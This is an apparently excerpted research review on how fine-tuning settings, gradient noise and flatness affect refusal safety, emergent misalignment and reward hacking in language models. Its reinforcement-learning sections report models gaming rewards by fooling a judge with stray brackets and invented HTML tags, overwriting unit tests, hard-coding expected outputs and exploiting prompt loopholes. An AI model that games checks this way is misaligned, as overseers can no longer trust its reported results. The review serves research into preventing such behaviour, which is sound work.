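Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poorly chosen training settings cause much of this damage. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, on Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 harmless instructions with answers. They then gave the model 520 harmful requests and counted an answer as unsafe if it contained none of a list of phrases typical of refusals, such as "I cannot". With standard settings, 15.96% of the answers (83) were unsafe. Tuning the batch size, learning rate, gradient accumulation and number of passes through the data reduced this to 4.62% (24). The drop is too large to be explained by the particular requests they used.

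Gradient accumulation adds up the gradients of several batches before each update, so it reduces noise as a larger batch does. More accumulation, larger batches and lower learning rates all reduced unsafe answers. Because these settings also slow learning, Kim and colleagues gave the slower runs more passes through the data and checked that the models were still useful. On MT-Bench, a test of instruction following that another model scores from 1 to 10, the tuned model got 4.89 and the standard one 4.46.

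This makes it unlikely that the tuned model had learned less from Dolly, but similar usefulness is a looser test of this than matched loss. On Alpaca, tuning cut unsafe answers from 18.46% to 8.08%, while the MT-Bench score fell from 4.98 to 4.67. The tuned models also did worse on a set of difficult but harmless requests. Llama's score fell from 80.5% to 74.8%, and Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3 lost 8.6 and 5.2 points. Some of the recovered refusals may therefore reflect a greater reluctance to answer anything that looks suspicious.

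Kim and colleagues also tried averaging the weights over time. If $\theta_t$ are the weights after update $t$, the averaged weights are

$$\bar\theta_t = \kappa\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\kappa)\,\theta_t,$$

starting from the original model. Averaging reduced unsafe answers to 2.70% on Dolly. For Llama this is only about ten fewer unsafe answers than tuning gave, which could be luck, but the advantage was clearer for Qwen (3.1% against 13.3%) and Phi (1.5% against 18.3%).

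They think averaging works because it retains part of the original model, but the formula doesn't explain this well. They give $\kappa$ as 0.1 in one place and 0.25 in another, and even at 0.25 the original weights make up less than a millionth of the average after ten updates. If training instead continues from the averaged weights, the formula only shortens each step by a quarter. The large effect probably depends on an implementation detail missing from the formula, such as repeatedly mixing in the original weights.

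### The safety basin

Kim and colleagues explain their results with the idea of a safety basin, which comes from *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024). In that work, researchers changed the weights of four open chat models in random directions and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. They found a region around each model's original weights, the safety basin, in which the model still refused. Outside it, the models complied much more often, although their text was still fluent. Larger models had wider basins. *AsFT* (2025) formally defines the basin as all changes along two random directions, up to a maximum size, that keep the rate of unsafe answers below a chosen threshold.

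On this account, small batches and high learning rates can easily push a model out of its safety basin. The region where the model stays useful is wider, so a developer who checks only usefulness won't notice the loss of safety. Kim and colleagues tested part of this by adding normally distributed noise to the weights. At a standard deviation of 0.004, refusal had disappeared, while usefulness was declining slowly.

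By a rough estimate, gradient noise alone would leave the model well inside that 0.004 threshold, but steps in a consistent direction could take it far outside. One pass through Dolly takes about 900 updates at 16 examples each (8 on each of two processors). With Adam and the standard learning rate of 0.00002, each update moves a parameter by at most about 0.00002. If noise made the direction of every step random, a parameter would typically end up 0.0006 from its starting value, because random steps add up in proportion to the square root of their number. If every step went the same way, it would end up 0.018 away.

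The comparison is imperfect because the added noise was isotropic, whereas gradient noise is usually concentrated in a few directions. A smaller movement in those directions might do more harm.

### Distance, direction and data

A simpler explanation for the tuning results is that the better settings kept the model closer to its starting weights. Larger batches mean fewer updates per pass over the data, and lower learning rates make each update smaller, so both reduce movement even without gradient noise.

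Several of Kim and colleagues' findings support this. The further a model's weights had moved from their original values, the more often it gave unsafe answers. Mixing the original weights back into a fine-tuned model restored refusal with little loss of usefulness. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones called an adapter, reduced unsafe answers on Dolly to 3.7%. The researchers attribute LoRA's success to its changing the weights less.

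But distance can't be the whole explanation, because small movements in a particular direction evidently do more harm than much larger random ones. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on ten examples designed to make it obey every instruction, after which 45.77% of its answers were unsafe. Even ten passes through ten examples, in batches of 8, amount to only about 20 updates. At the standard learning rate, those could move each parameter by only about 0.0004, a tenth of the random noise that destroyed refusal. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that 100 harmless examples can also be enough to damage safety severely.

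A penalty on large changes to the weights also had little effect, reducing unsafe answers from 15.96% to 14.42% on Dolly and not at all on Alpaca. The penalty may have been too weak to keep the weights close to the original, or may have restricted movement in the wrong directions.

ORCA is another harmless collection of instructions and answers. After fine-tuning on 15,000 ORCA examples, about as many as in Dolly, the model gave no unsafe answers, and after 50,000 it gave one. It also scored higher on MT-Bench than the models trained on Dolly and Alpaca with standard settings. Changing the data thus made a bigger difference than all the tuning of training settings did. Kim and colleagues found that ORCA was the dataset most similar to a set of safety examples, but its similarity was only 0.013 on a scale where identical data score 1, which they consider too low to explain the result.

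None of these experiments isolates gradient noise. A better test would compare batch sizes across runs with the same number of updates, final training loss and final distance from the original weights. Experimenters could also restore the noise artificially in a large-batch run, as Hoffer and colleagues did with image classifiers. If refusal then fell, noise would be the likely cause.

### When broken answers count as unsafe

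Comparisons of settings also depend on how researchers measure safety. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 unsafe requests from four benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 classified the answers as safe or unsafe, and another model assessed whether they complied with the request.

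Some of the datasets required very short answers. After learning to answer multiple-choice science questions with a single letter, models often answered harmful requests with a single letter too. After training on true-or-false questions, one model answered "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder. Llama Guard classified that answer as unsafe, although it gave no help. On the multiple-choice data, the measured rate of unsafe answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and from 6.8% to 35.8% for one with 8 billion. Much of this increase occurred because the models had lost the ability to write a sensible reply.

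Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Aligned but Fragile*. They quantized Qwen2-7B-Instruct, storing its weights and internal values less precisely, in only 4 bits each. This destroyed the model's ability to predict ordinary text. One judge rated 0% of its answers harmful, Llama Guard classified 72% as unsafe, and a check for refusal phrases counted 100% as unsafe.

This matters for hyperparameter comparisons because a high learning rate can make a model overfit the answer format. If a judge counts the resulting nonsense as unsafe, a gentler setting will appear to protect refusal even if it only preserves the model's ability to write sentences. Kim and colleagues' list of refusal phrases has this weakness, since a single-letter answer contains none of the phrases and so counts as unsafe. The list can also make the opposite error, because a harmful answer that includes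 the word "illegal" counts as safe.

Their main result is probably not an artefact of this kind. Dolly and Alpaca contain free-form answers, and a second judge, GPT-4o, ranked the Dolly models in the same order. On its scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful), the average was 1.59 with standard settings, 1.34 with tuned settings and 1.02 with averaging. But the benefit varied by benchmark. On requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards, tuning reduced Llama's unsafe answers only from 57.5% to 48.9%. On a test of toxic text, tuning made the model slightly worse (5.7% to 6.4%).

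Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the choice of benchmark could reverse a conclusion about safety. After training on school mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. The two judges also disagreed at times. For the smallest Llama model, the rate of harmful answers sometimes fell during training while the rate of compliance rose.

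Safety usually got worse during the first two passes through the data and then improved, so the ranking of two learning rates could be different after one pass than after five. The recovery also counts against the view that damage simply grows with the weights' distance from their starting point, unless the weights moved back towards it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know what causes the recovery.

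They recommend choosing settings by accuracy on the fine-tuning task and always checking how coherent the answers are. Their experiments give little direct evidence about noise. They varied the size and placement of the LoRA adapter and the number of passes over the data, but kept the learning rate fixed and reduced the batch size only when a run didn't fit in memory.

### Broad misalignment under 29 learning-rate schedules

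In the experiments so far, the fine-tuning data were harmless or nearly so, and the test requests were harmful. In experiments on emergent misalignment, the fine-tuning data are bad, and most of the test questions are ordinary and about other subjects.

The effect is uneven. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on code with security holes and had another model score its answers to unrelated questions from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless). The average score fell from 100 to 83 when a user complained of being bored and from 97 to 80 when a user wanted to make money quickly, but it hardly changed on a question about dinner guests. Answers to each of the first two prompts also varied widely, from harmless to very harmful.

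If several solutions fit the narrow data equally well, and some are less broadly harmful than others, noise or step size might determine which one training reaches. Zhang and colleagues looked for such solutions by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with 29 learning-rate schedules, for about 300 steps per run. Some schedules raised the learning rate during a warm-up and then lowered it along a cosine curve, with or without restarts. Others raised and lowered it repeatedly. A high learning rate brings larger steps and more noise, which could move the model to a different solution, and a low rate then lets it settle there.

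To allow for how well each run had learned the bad advice, they used the Max Score Difference. This is the largest difference in alignment score between any two runs where the run with the higher score also has the lower training loss. For example, suppose run A ends with a loss of 1.0 and a score of 60, and run B with a loss of 1.1 and a score of 50. Run A has learned the bad advice better but is less misaligned, so the pair counts, with a difference of 10. If run A had scored 45, the pair would not count.

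The differences seemed large at first, at 16 to 17 points on the 24 questions from the original work on emergent misalignment, but they shrank as the number of questions grew. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the difference in harmlessness scores was 15.7 points with 24 questions, 9.6 with 50, 4.9 with 100 and 2.1 with 320.

This is because the measure uses the most extreme pair. Suppose all 29 runs were equally misaligned and each average score had a random error of about 4 points. The highest and lowest scores would typically be about 16 points apart, and the Max Score Difference would be nearly as large. Generating 100 answers to each question doesn't solve the problem, because runs can also differ in which questions they answer badly, and only adding more questions will average out that variation.

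The measure shrank faster than random error would. Going from 24 to 320 questions reduces random error by a factor of about 3.7, but the measure fell by a factor of about 7. This makes sense if the usual link between lower loss and more misalignment held here too. The better-trained run in each pair would then have the lower true score, and it could score higher only if the error were large enough to outweigh that difference. The correlation between training loss and harmlessness was 0.75 on the 320 questions, which is consistent with this explanation.

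With enough questions, no schedule produced a model that had learned the financial advice just as well but was clearly less misaligned. A schedule could still reduce misalignment by one or two points. Zhang and colleagues say that the runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima that are equally bad.

The result is also narrow, because all 29 schedules were tested on one model and one dataset using LoRA adapters, which restrict how training can change the weights. Training might reach other solutions when every weight can change. The schedules also may not have varied the training much. Cyclic schedules with the same learning rate had very similar loss curves, and the cosine runs differed early on but converged by the end. Because noise and step length varied together, even a positive result would not have identified noise as the cause.

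There is also some reason to expect noise to increase broad misalignment. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found the broadly misaligned solution more efficient and more stable than one that misbehaves only in the narrow area. If "more stable" here means flatter, the theories in which noise favours flat minima predict that more noise would have this effect.

Much of the outcome may be settled before fine-tuning starts. Zhang and colleagues recorded the original model's internal activity as it read each test question, and from this alone could predict roughly 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers would be. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment is also highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, such as the length of the answers.

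### Safety training with random perturbations

The remaining experiment asks how to make refusal survive disturbances after training. Liu and colleagues took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gave it 100 steps of ordinary gradient training on safety data, and followed these with 10 steps of zeroth-order optimization. Each estimate compares the loss at two points on either side of the current parameters $\theta$, along a random direction $v$:

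$$\hat g = \frac{L(\theta+\beta v) - L(\theta-\beta v)}{2\beta}\,v.$$

If the loss is lower on one side, the step moves the parameters that way. Averaged over many random directions, this lowers the mean loss in a small neighbourhood of $\theta$, which for small $\beta$ is approximately

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\beta^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H).$$

The second term penalizes curvature, so the method should favour flat regions in which refusal survives small changes to the weights. Liu and colleagues prove that if the gradient is exactly zero, one small enough zeroth-order step reduces the expected harm from random perturbations. These perturbations are isotropic and don't depend on which examples are in the batch, so a success would be evidence that flatness protects refusal, but not that gradient noise does.

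To test robustness, they added random noise to the finished model's weights or to its activations (the internal values it computes while running). They also tried a version that applied the zeroth-order steps only to the four layers that seemed to harm safety most when disturbed. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests with its own judge.

| Disturbance | Original model | After 100 gradient steps | After 10 more zeroth-order steps, all layers | After 10 more zeroth-order steps, four layers |
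|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| Weight noise, level 2 | 16.7% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Activation noise, level 0.08 | 20.3% | 15.3% | 14.4% | 13.7% |
| Activation noise, level 0.10 | 25.7% | 21.1% | 19.7% | 19.9% |

Ordinary gradient training accounts for most of the improvement in every row. Under weight noise, which most resembles the perturbations used in training, zeroth-order steps on all layers made no difference at level 2. Ten steps probably can't do much, because in a model with 8 billion parameters a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, with a typical cosine of about 0.00001. The steps also hardly changed the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

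The four-layer version did better under weight noise, but the choice of layers doesn't seem to be the reason. Liu and colleagues also selected layers by two standard methods for finding weights a model can do without. Those versions updated mostly different layers, yet both gave the same 10.7% at this noise level and predicted text almost equally well. A shared cause is more likely, possibly the lower-precision number format in which the researchers stored the selected-layer models.

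Luck could explain much of the difference in harmful-answer rates after quantization. With 4-bit weights, the rate was 9.0% after gradient training, 6.7% after zeroth-order steps on all layers, and 9.0%, 11.3% and 13.7% for the three versions that updated selected layers. Before quantization, all of these models predicted text about equally well and gave harmful answers at nearly the same rate. Rounding the weights can apparently shift the rate by several points in either direction.

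The evidence for activation noise is more consistent. Zeroth-order steps on all layers reduced harmful answers by about 1 to 1.5 points at the two levels in the table, and two other ways of judging the answers also showed a reduction. On Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the rate under strong activation noise fell from 13.9% to 11.7%, although it rose slightly under one level of weight noise. Liu and colleagues also found fewer unsafe answers with the combined method than with 110 steps of gradient training, so the benefit doesn't come only from ten extra steps. But differences of about a point are hard to interpret, because two reported figures for the same model under the same weight noise differ by more than that (15.6% and 17.3% by the refusal-phrase test).

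## Reinforcement-learning experiments on reward hacking

Fine-tuning uses a fixed set of examples, whereas in reinforcement learning a language model writes its own answers, gets a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. The reward is usually a proxy for what the developer wants, and can come from a reward model trained on human preferences, a program that checks answers, or another language model acting as a judge. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists strong optimization among the causes of reward hacking, because it pushes models towards unusual answers on which the proxy is unreliable. A setting that speeds up training can therefore make reward hacking start earlier, regardless of its effect on gradient noise.

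### Noise from prompts and from answers

In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy. Write $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability that it gives answer $a$ to prompt $s$, $R$ for the reward and $J$ for the expected reward. The policy gradient is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[(R(s,a) - b(s))\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\big].$$

The factor $\nabla \log \pi$ points in the direction that makes the answer more likely. The baseline $b(s)$ depends on the prompt but not on the answer. Subtracting it from the reward can greatly reduce noise without changing the expected gradient, because $\nabla \log \pi$ averages to zero over the policy's answers. For example, suppose a model with one parameter gives two answers equally often, with rewards 11 and 10, and $\nabla \log \pi$ is 0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second. Without a baseline, a single sampled answer gives a gradient of 5.5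 or −5, and the average is 0.25. With a baseline of 10.5, either answer gives 0.25.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples several answers to each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. For a batch of $M$ prompts with $N$ answers each, the total variance of the gradient is approximately

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(V_{\text{prompt}} + \frac{V_{\text{answer}}}{N}\right),$$

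where $V_{\text{prompt}}$ measures how much the expected gradient differs between prompts and $V_{\text{answer}}$ measures the noise from sampling one answer to a given prompt. If these are 1 and 8, a batch of 32 prompts with 8 answers each has variance 0.063. Doubling the number of prompts halves this, but doubling the number of answers reduces it only to 0.047. Even a batch containing every training prompt would still have noise from the answers. Removing that noise means averaging over every possible answer, which is impossible for an ordinary language model.

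The number of answers in a group also affects what the model discovers. GRPO gets no gradient from a group whose answers all earn the same reward. *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) notes that a group of $N$ answers contains at least one correct answer with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, where $p$ is the probability that a single answer is correct. The same formula applies to hacks, so a hack that the model produces 1% of the time appears in 15% of groups of 16 and 47% of groups of 64.

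In standard GRPO, changing the number of answers per prompt changes the average update as well as the noise, much as changing the batch size does under Adam and Muon. A larger group finds a hack more often, but each answer has less weight, so this alone doesn't strengthen the expected push towards the hack. The push grows because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the 1% hack is the only way to score on a prompt, this division makes the average push towards it about 1.8 times as strong with 64 answers as with 16.

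### From flat maxima to an accurate reward

The usual protection against reward hacking is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty therefore also limits how much the model can learn. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead try to steer training towards answers that the proxy reward scores accurately. They argue that hacks are often at sharp maxima of the proxy reward. For instance, a judge might give a wrong answer a high score only when it has one particular format.

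Gradient regularization maximizes the expected proxy reward $J$ minus $\gamma\|\nabla J\|^2$. SGD implicitly applies a penalty of this form, but here the developer adds it explicitly and chooses its strength $\gamma$. The penalty favours flat maxima, where small changes to the parameters barely lower the reward.

To connect flat maxima to answers, they treat answers as points in a continuous space and assume that the policy draws them from a normal distribution with a fixed spread. Changing the parameters moves the centre of that distribution, so if the reward barely falls when the parameters change, it also barely falls when the typical answer shifts slightly. Provided the slope of the proxy reward doesn't change too abruptly, such a policy rarely produces sharp pairs, meaning two answers within $\delta$ of each other whose proxy rewards differ by more than $K$.

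The last step assumes that the true reward changes gradually, by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The true rewards of two answers in a sharp pair then differ by at most $L\delta$, so if $K$ is larger than $L\delta$, the proxy must be wrong about the pair. In the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, people prefer one answer to another with probability $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ is the difference in reward. Ackermann and colleagues measure the proxy's error by its excess preference loss, which is the cross-entropy of its predicted preferences minus that of the true reward. They prove that

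$$\text{excess loss} \;\ge\; 2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 P,$$

where $P$ is the probability that two answers from the policy form a sharp pair.

For example, let $K = 2$, $L\delta = 0.5$ and $P = 0.1$. In every sharp pair, the proxy predicts that people will prefer one answer at least 88% of the time, but the true figure is at most 62%. Twice the square of this gap is about 0.13, and multiplying by $P$ gives a bound of about 0.013. This error is small compared with the total loss of 0.69 from predicting 50% for every pair.

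The bound also works in only one direction. A policy with many sharp pairs must have an inaccurate proxy, but the proxy can be inaccurate even when there are no sharp pairs, because its errors can vary smoothly. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour flat but incorrect maxima, and so could even cause hacking. They also note that language models choose discrete tokens rather than drawing from a normal distribution, and that it is hard to define a distance between answers. In mathematics, changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong, so the true reward may not change gradually.

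### Reference resets on summaries

The first experiments used an indirect method called reference resets. Training keeps the KL penalty, but the current model replaces the reference at regular intervals, usually every 200 steps. The task was to summarize Reddit posts. A large reward model served as the true reward and labelled the preferences used to train a smaller proxy, so the experimenters could measure how accurate the proxy remained.

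In a model with 1 billion parameters, the gradient grew sharply after each reset and shrank once the reward had levelled off. The proxy's preference loss and sharpness shrank with it. Sharpness was measured as the largest drop in reward over 32 random changes to the parameters. This separate measurement matters because the gradient tends to shrink near any maximum, flat or sharp.

Resets raised the share of summaries that beat a reference summary from 62.2% to 78.1% for this model, and from 54.1% to 70.2% for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They made almost no difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model (82.5% and 82.0%).

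The resets seem to do more than loosen the KL penalty. In theory, the best policy after $i$ rounds is the same as with a single penalty $i$ times weaker. But using a weaker penalty from the start did not match the resets, and neither did weakening it on the same schedule, so the path of training seems to matter. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit to the implicit gradient penalty of SGD, but they did not vary the gradient noise to test this.

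### Gradient regularization with three kinds of reward

The direct method estimates the penalty from two gradients. The algorithm computes the gradient $g_1$ of the loss (the negative reward), takes a tiny trial step $\varepsilon g_1$ that makes the loss worse, and computes the gradient $g_2$ there, using the same sampled answers. It then updates the parameters with

$$g_1 + \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}(g_2 - g_1).$$

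When the reward model was trained on preferences between answers to general instructions, gradient regularization did better than a KL penalty at every model size tested. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters beat a reference answer 44.2% of the time with no penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularization. The researchers repeated the whole process at 1.5 billion parameters with three reward models. Gradient regularization helped most when the reward model was weak, while resets did slightly better with the strongest one.

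The clearest evidence on reward hacking comes from experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. In one version of the reward, a program checked the answer and its format. In the other, a small language model was given the right answer and rated correctness from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy on test questions.

| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
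|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the models learned to fool the judge with unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags. The larger model's accuracy collapsed to 1.9%, far below where it started. The gradient's length increased as hacking began. Gradient regularization prevented the collapse, but the judge's weaknesses still lowered the smaller model's accuracy, which ended 15 points below what it reached with the program's reward.

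The evidence from the program's reward was much weaker. Without regularization, the smaller model earned more for format and less for correct answers. On a harder mathematics dataset, the larger model's accuracy on the most difficult questions rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3%. With regularization, it reached 16.2%. Ackermann and colleagues describe both patterns as forms of reward hacking, but they look more like uneven learning, because neither involves a model getting credit for a wrong answer.

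These results show that a deliberate penalty can prevent some hacking, but they don't show that ordinary gradient noise does. On each task, every method used the same batch size and eight answers per prompt, though the regularized runs used a higher learning rate (0.000005 instead of 0.000003) because it suited them better. An ablation on the summarization task suggests that the penalty works better with less noise. Sampling fresh answers for $g_2$ is more faithful to the theory, but its best result was 53.0%, against 58.4% when the same answers were reused. With fresh answers, the noise in the two gradients no longer cancels, and dividing by a tiny $\varepsilon$ magnifies what remains.

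### Sharpness-aware training

In the mathematics experiments, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ were both 0.001, so the update reduces to $g_2$, the gradient after a small step in the wrong direction. Except for the length of that step, this is sharpness-aware minimization, which reduced forgetting in Watts and colleagues' pretraining experiments. Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) applied sharpness-aware minimization directly to GRPO in *Flat-RLVR*, taking a sharpness-aware step at regular intervals and ordinary steps in between.

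The method was designed to preserve variety rather than prevent hacking. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on a few successful solutions, so the model loses others it could once find. On a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, the method left the weights in a much flatter region of the loss. Random changes to the weights raised the loss by 0.060, compared with 0.443 after ordinary GRPO. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 64.8% to 67.3%, while its accuracy on a single attempt stayed about the same (15.6% and 15.2%). The gain at 256 attempts is within the uncertainty of the averages, but a gain appeared in both model families and with all three versions of GRPO tested.

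The result shows that a flatness penalty can change which answers a model gives. The theory in *Flat-RLVR* counts every answer that earns the reward as correct, so if the checker accepts a hack, the same mechanism could preserve either rare honest solutions or rare hacks.

### When the loophole is reliable

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report results less favourable to flatness in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole, and measured its true reward on problems without one. Under ordinary training, the model exploited the loophole and reached a proxy reward of nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps.

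| Method | True reward after one pass | True reward after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection onto 1 direction | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Projection onto 10 directions | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Both flatness methods delayed hacking but did not prevent it. This may be the flat but wrong maximum that Ackermann and colleagues warned about. Fooling a judge with odd brackets may depend on their exact form, whereas a loophole that always works can keep earning reward even when the model's weights or wording change slightly. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and a stronger penalty might have delayed hacking for longer.

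The projection method controls the direction of each update instead. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers train the model briefly on clean examples and use a singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which each weight matrix changes its output. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of the gradient that lies in those directions. With one direction, the model did not reach the hacking stage within 400 steps, while with five or ten it stayed out of that stage for 200 steps.

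They chose this method after comparing the main direction of change at steps 20 and 80. The two directions had an average similarity of about 0.8 across most types of weight matrix in a clean run, and about 0.2 lower in a hacking run. But learning to hack may cause the change of direction, since using a loophole and solving problems are different skills. The projection also has an advantage over the flatness methods because it uses clean examples of what the model should learn. Its success is therefore as much evidence about the value of good data as about the geometry of training.

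### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies add noise to the parameters themselves. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025), each iteration makes 30 copies of a language model and adds independent normal noise $\sigma\varepsilon_n$ to the parameters $\theta$ of each copy, equally in all directions. The algorithm measures the reward each copy earns, rescales the 30 rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and moves the original model towards the copies that did well:

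$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{30}\sum_{n=1}^{30} Z_n \varepsilon_n,$$

where $Z_n$ is the rescaled reward and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Like the zeroth-order safety training described earlier, this favours flat maxima.

To compare this with GRPO, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer concisely. The reward was easy to hack because it depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer, not on whether the answer was right. They trained on two prompts, tested on eight others, and repeated each setting with four seeds.

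GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols when it had no KL penalty or a weak one of 0.01, but not when the penalty was 0.0167 or more. Evolution strategies never hacked the reward, even without a KL penalty. Qiu and colleagues don't report how many GRPO runs hacked, so the size of the difference is hard to judge. Their two best settings for evolution strategies cover eight runs. If GRPO hacked in one run out of four, a method with the same tendency would still produce eight runs without hacking about 10% of the time.

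The two methods also differ in several ways besides noise:

- Evolution strategies tested each copy using its most likely answer, while GRPO sampled answers at random. GRPO could therefore stumble on a rare string of symbols and reinforce it, but a copy under evolution strategies would have to prefer that string to every alternative.
- GRPO changed the model's behaviour more. At almost the same reward (0.911 and 0.919), the average KL divergence from the original model was 1.59 for GRPO and 0.81 for evolution strategies.
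- GRPO follows a computed gradient, while evolution strategies can move only along combinations of 30 random directions.

In one sense, evolution strategies have far more noise. Even if the rewards were unrelated to the perturbations, each parameter would move by about 0.0001 per iteration at a learning rate of 0.0005, and would typically end up 0.003 from its starting value after 1,000 iterations. On an arithmetic task, the measured changes in most models looked much like such a random walk.

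Qiu and colleagues suggest that parameter noise smooths a jagged reward landscape, so that training no longer favours a narrow hack, but they say this still needs direct evidence. One useful test would run evolution strategies with randomly sampled answers. If hacking then appeared, the way of choosing answers would explain more of the difference in hacking between evolution strategies and GRPO than the parameter noise does. Another test would add matched isotropic noise to GRPO's updates.

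### Batch size, number of answers and the onset of hacking

The most direct evidence on ordinary training settings comes from *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026). They ran GRPO 325 times on programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and 33 combinations of settings. One set of problems let the model overwrite the tests that checked its code. The other showed the model some of the tests, so it could hard-code the expected outputs. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks.

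Sampling more answers per prompt, within a range of 16 to 64, could make hacking start earlier. If gradient noise caused hacking, we would expect the opposite, since more answers mean less noise. The researchers' explanation is that a larger group is more likely to contain a hack, which training can then reinforce. GRPO's rescaling of rewards could add to the effect, as in the calculation above. The learning rate also changed when hacking started, though not necessarily through noise.

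Chance also had a large influence. The researchers repeated training ten times for eight of the combinations. When they used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five, the average error was 23.5%. With only one or two runs per setting, a researcher could easily mistake chance variation for an effect of batch size. The order of the training problems mattered more. Four orders chosen with the help of a simulator delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary orders of the same problems.

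Comparing runs after equal numbers of steps also favours settings that learn more slowly. *Two Clocks* (2026) reports GRPO experiments over a sixteenfold range of batch sizes, with the learning rate proportional to the square root of the batch size. Beyond a certain batch size, the number of samples needed to reach a given accuracy grew with the batch size raised to a power between 0.15 and 0.44, depending on the learning rate. With those exponents, training with a batch 16 times as large takes 1.5 to 3.4 times as many samples. Two runs with different batch sizes can therefore be at different stages of learning after equal steps or equal samples. A better test of noise would compare how much the runs hack when they have reached the same accuracy on honest solutions.

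The amount of data can also change when reward hacking begins, even if the noise settings stay fixed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that a model trained on a random fifth of the original problems, with every other setting unchanged, learned to hack its judge sooner. Its skill at persuading the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than its skill at correct mathematics.

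### Hacking with exact gradients

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) used a model small enough that gradient noise could be removed entirely. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters answered 64 multiplication questions, each with 100 possible answers, so the researchers could compute the gradient over every question and every answer. For each question, the checker accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer. The researchers varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer.

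In theory, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every rewarded answer to a question by the same factor. The hack fraction, the share of rewarded answers that are wrong, should therefore stay at its starting value of about 0.13. Training departed from this even without noise. The hack fraction fell to 0.025 when each question had its own wrong answer, and ended at 0.16 (standard error 0.05) when all 64 questions shared one.

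Training on one question affects the model's answers to the others because the questions share parameters. The model becomes more likely to give a wrong answer everywhere when it trains on a question where that answer is accepted, and less likely when it trains on one where the answer is rejected. When the researchers gave every question its own parameters, the number of questions sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference.

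The learning rate strongly affected hacking even without gradient noise. When all the questions shared one wrong answer, raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.003 increased the average rise in the hack fraction from 0.03 to 0.60. When each question had a separate wrong answer, the hack fraction fell in all ten seeds at the three lowest learning rates and rose in all ten at the two highest, where accuracy also collapsed. The same effect of step size may explain why a large language model hacks more at a higher learning rate, if an experiment finds that it does.

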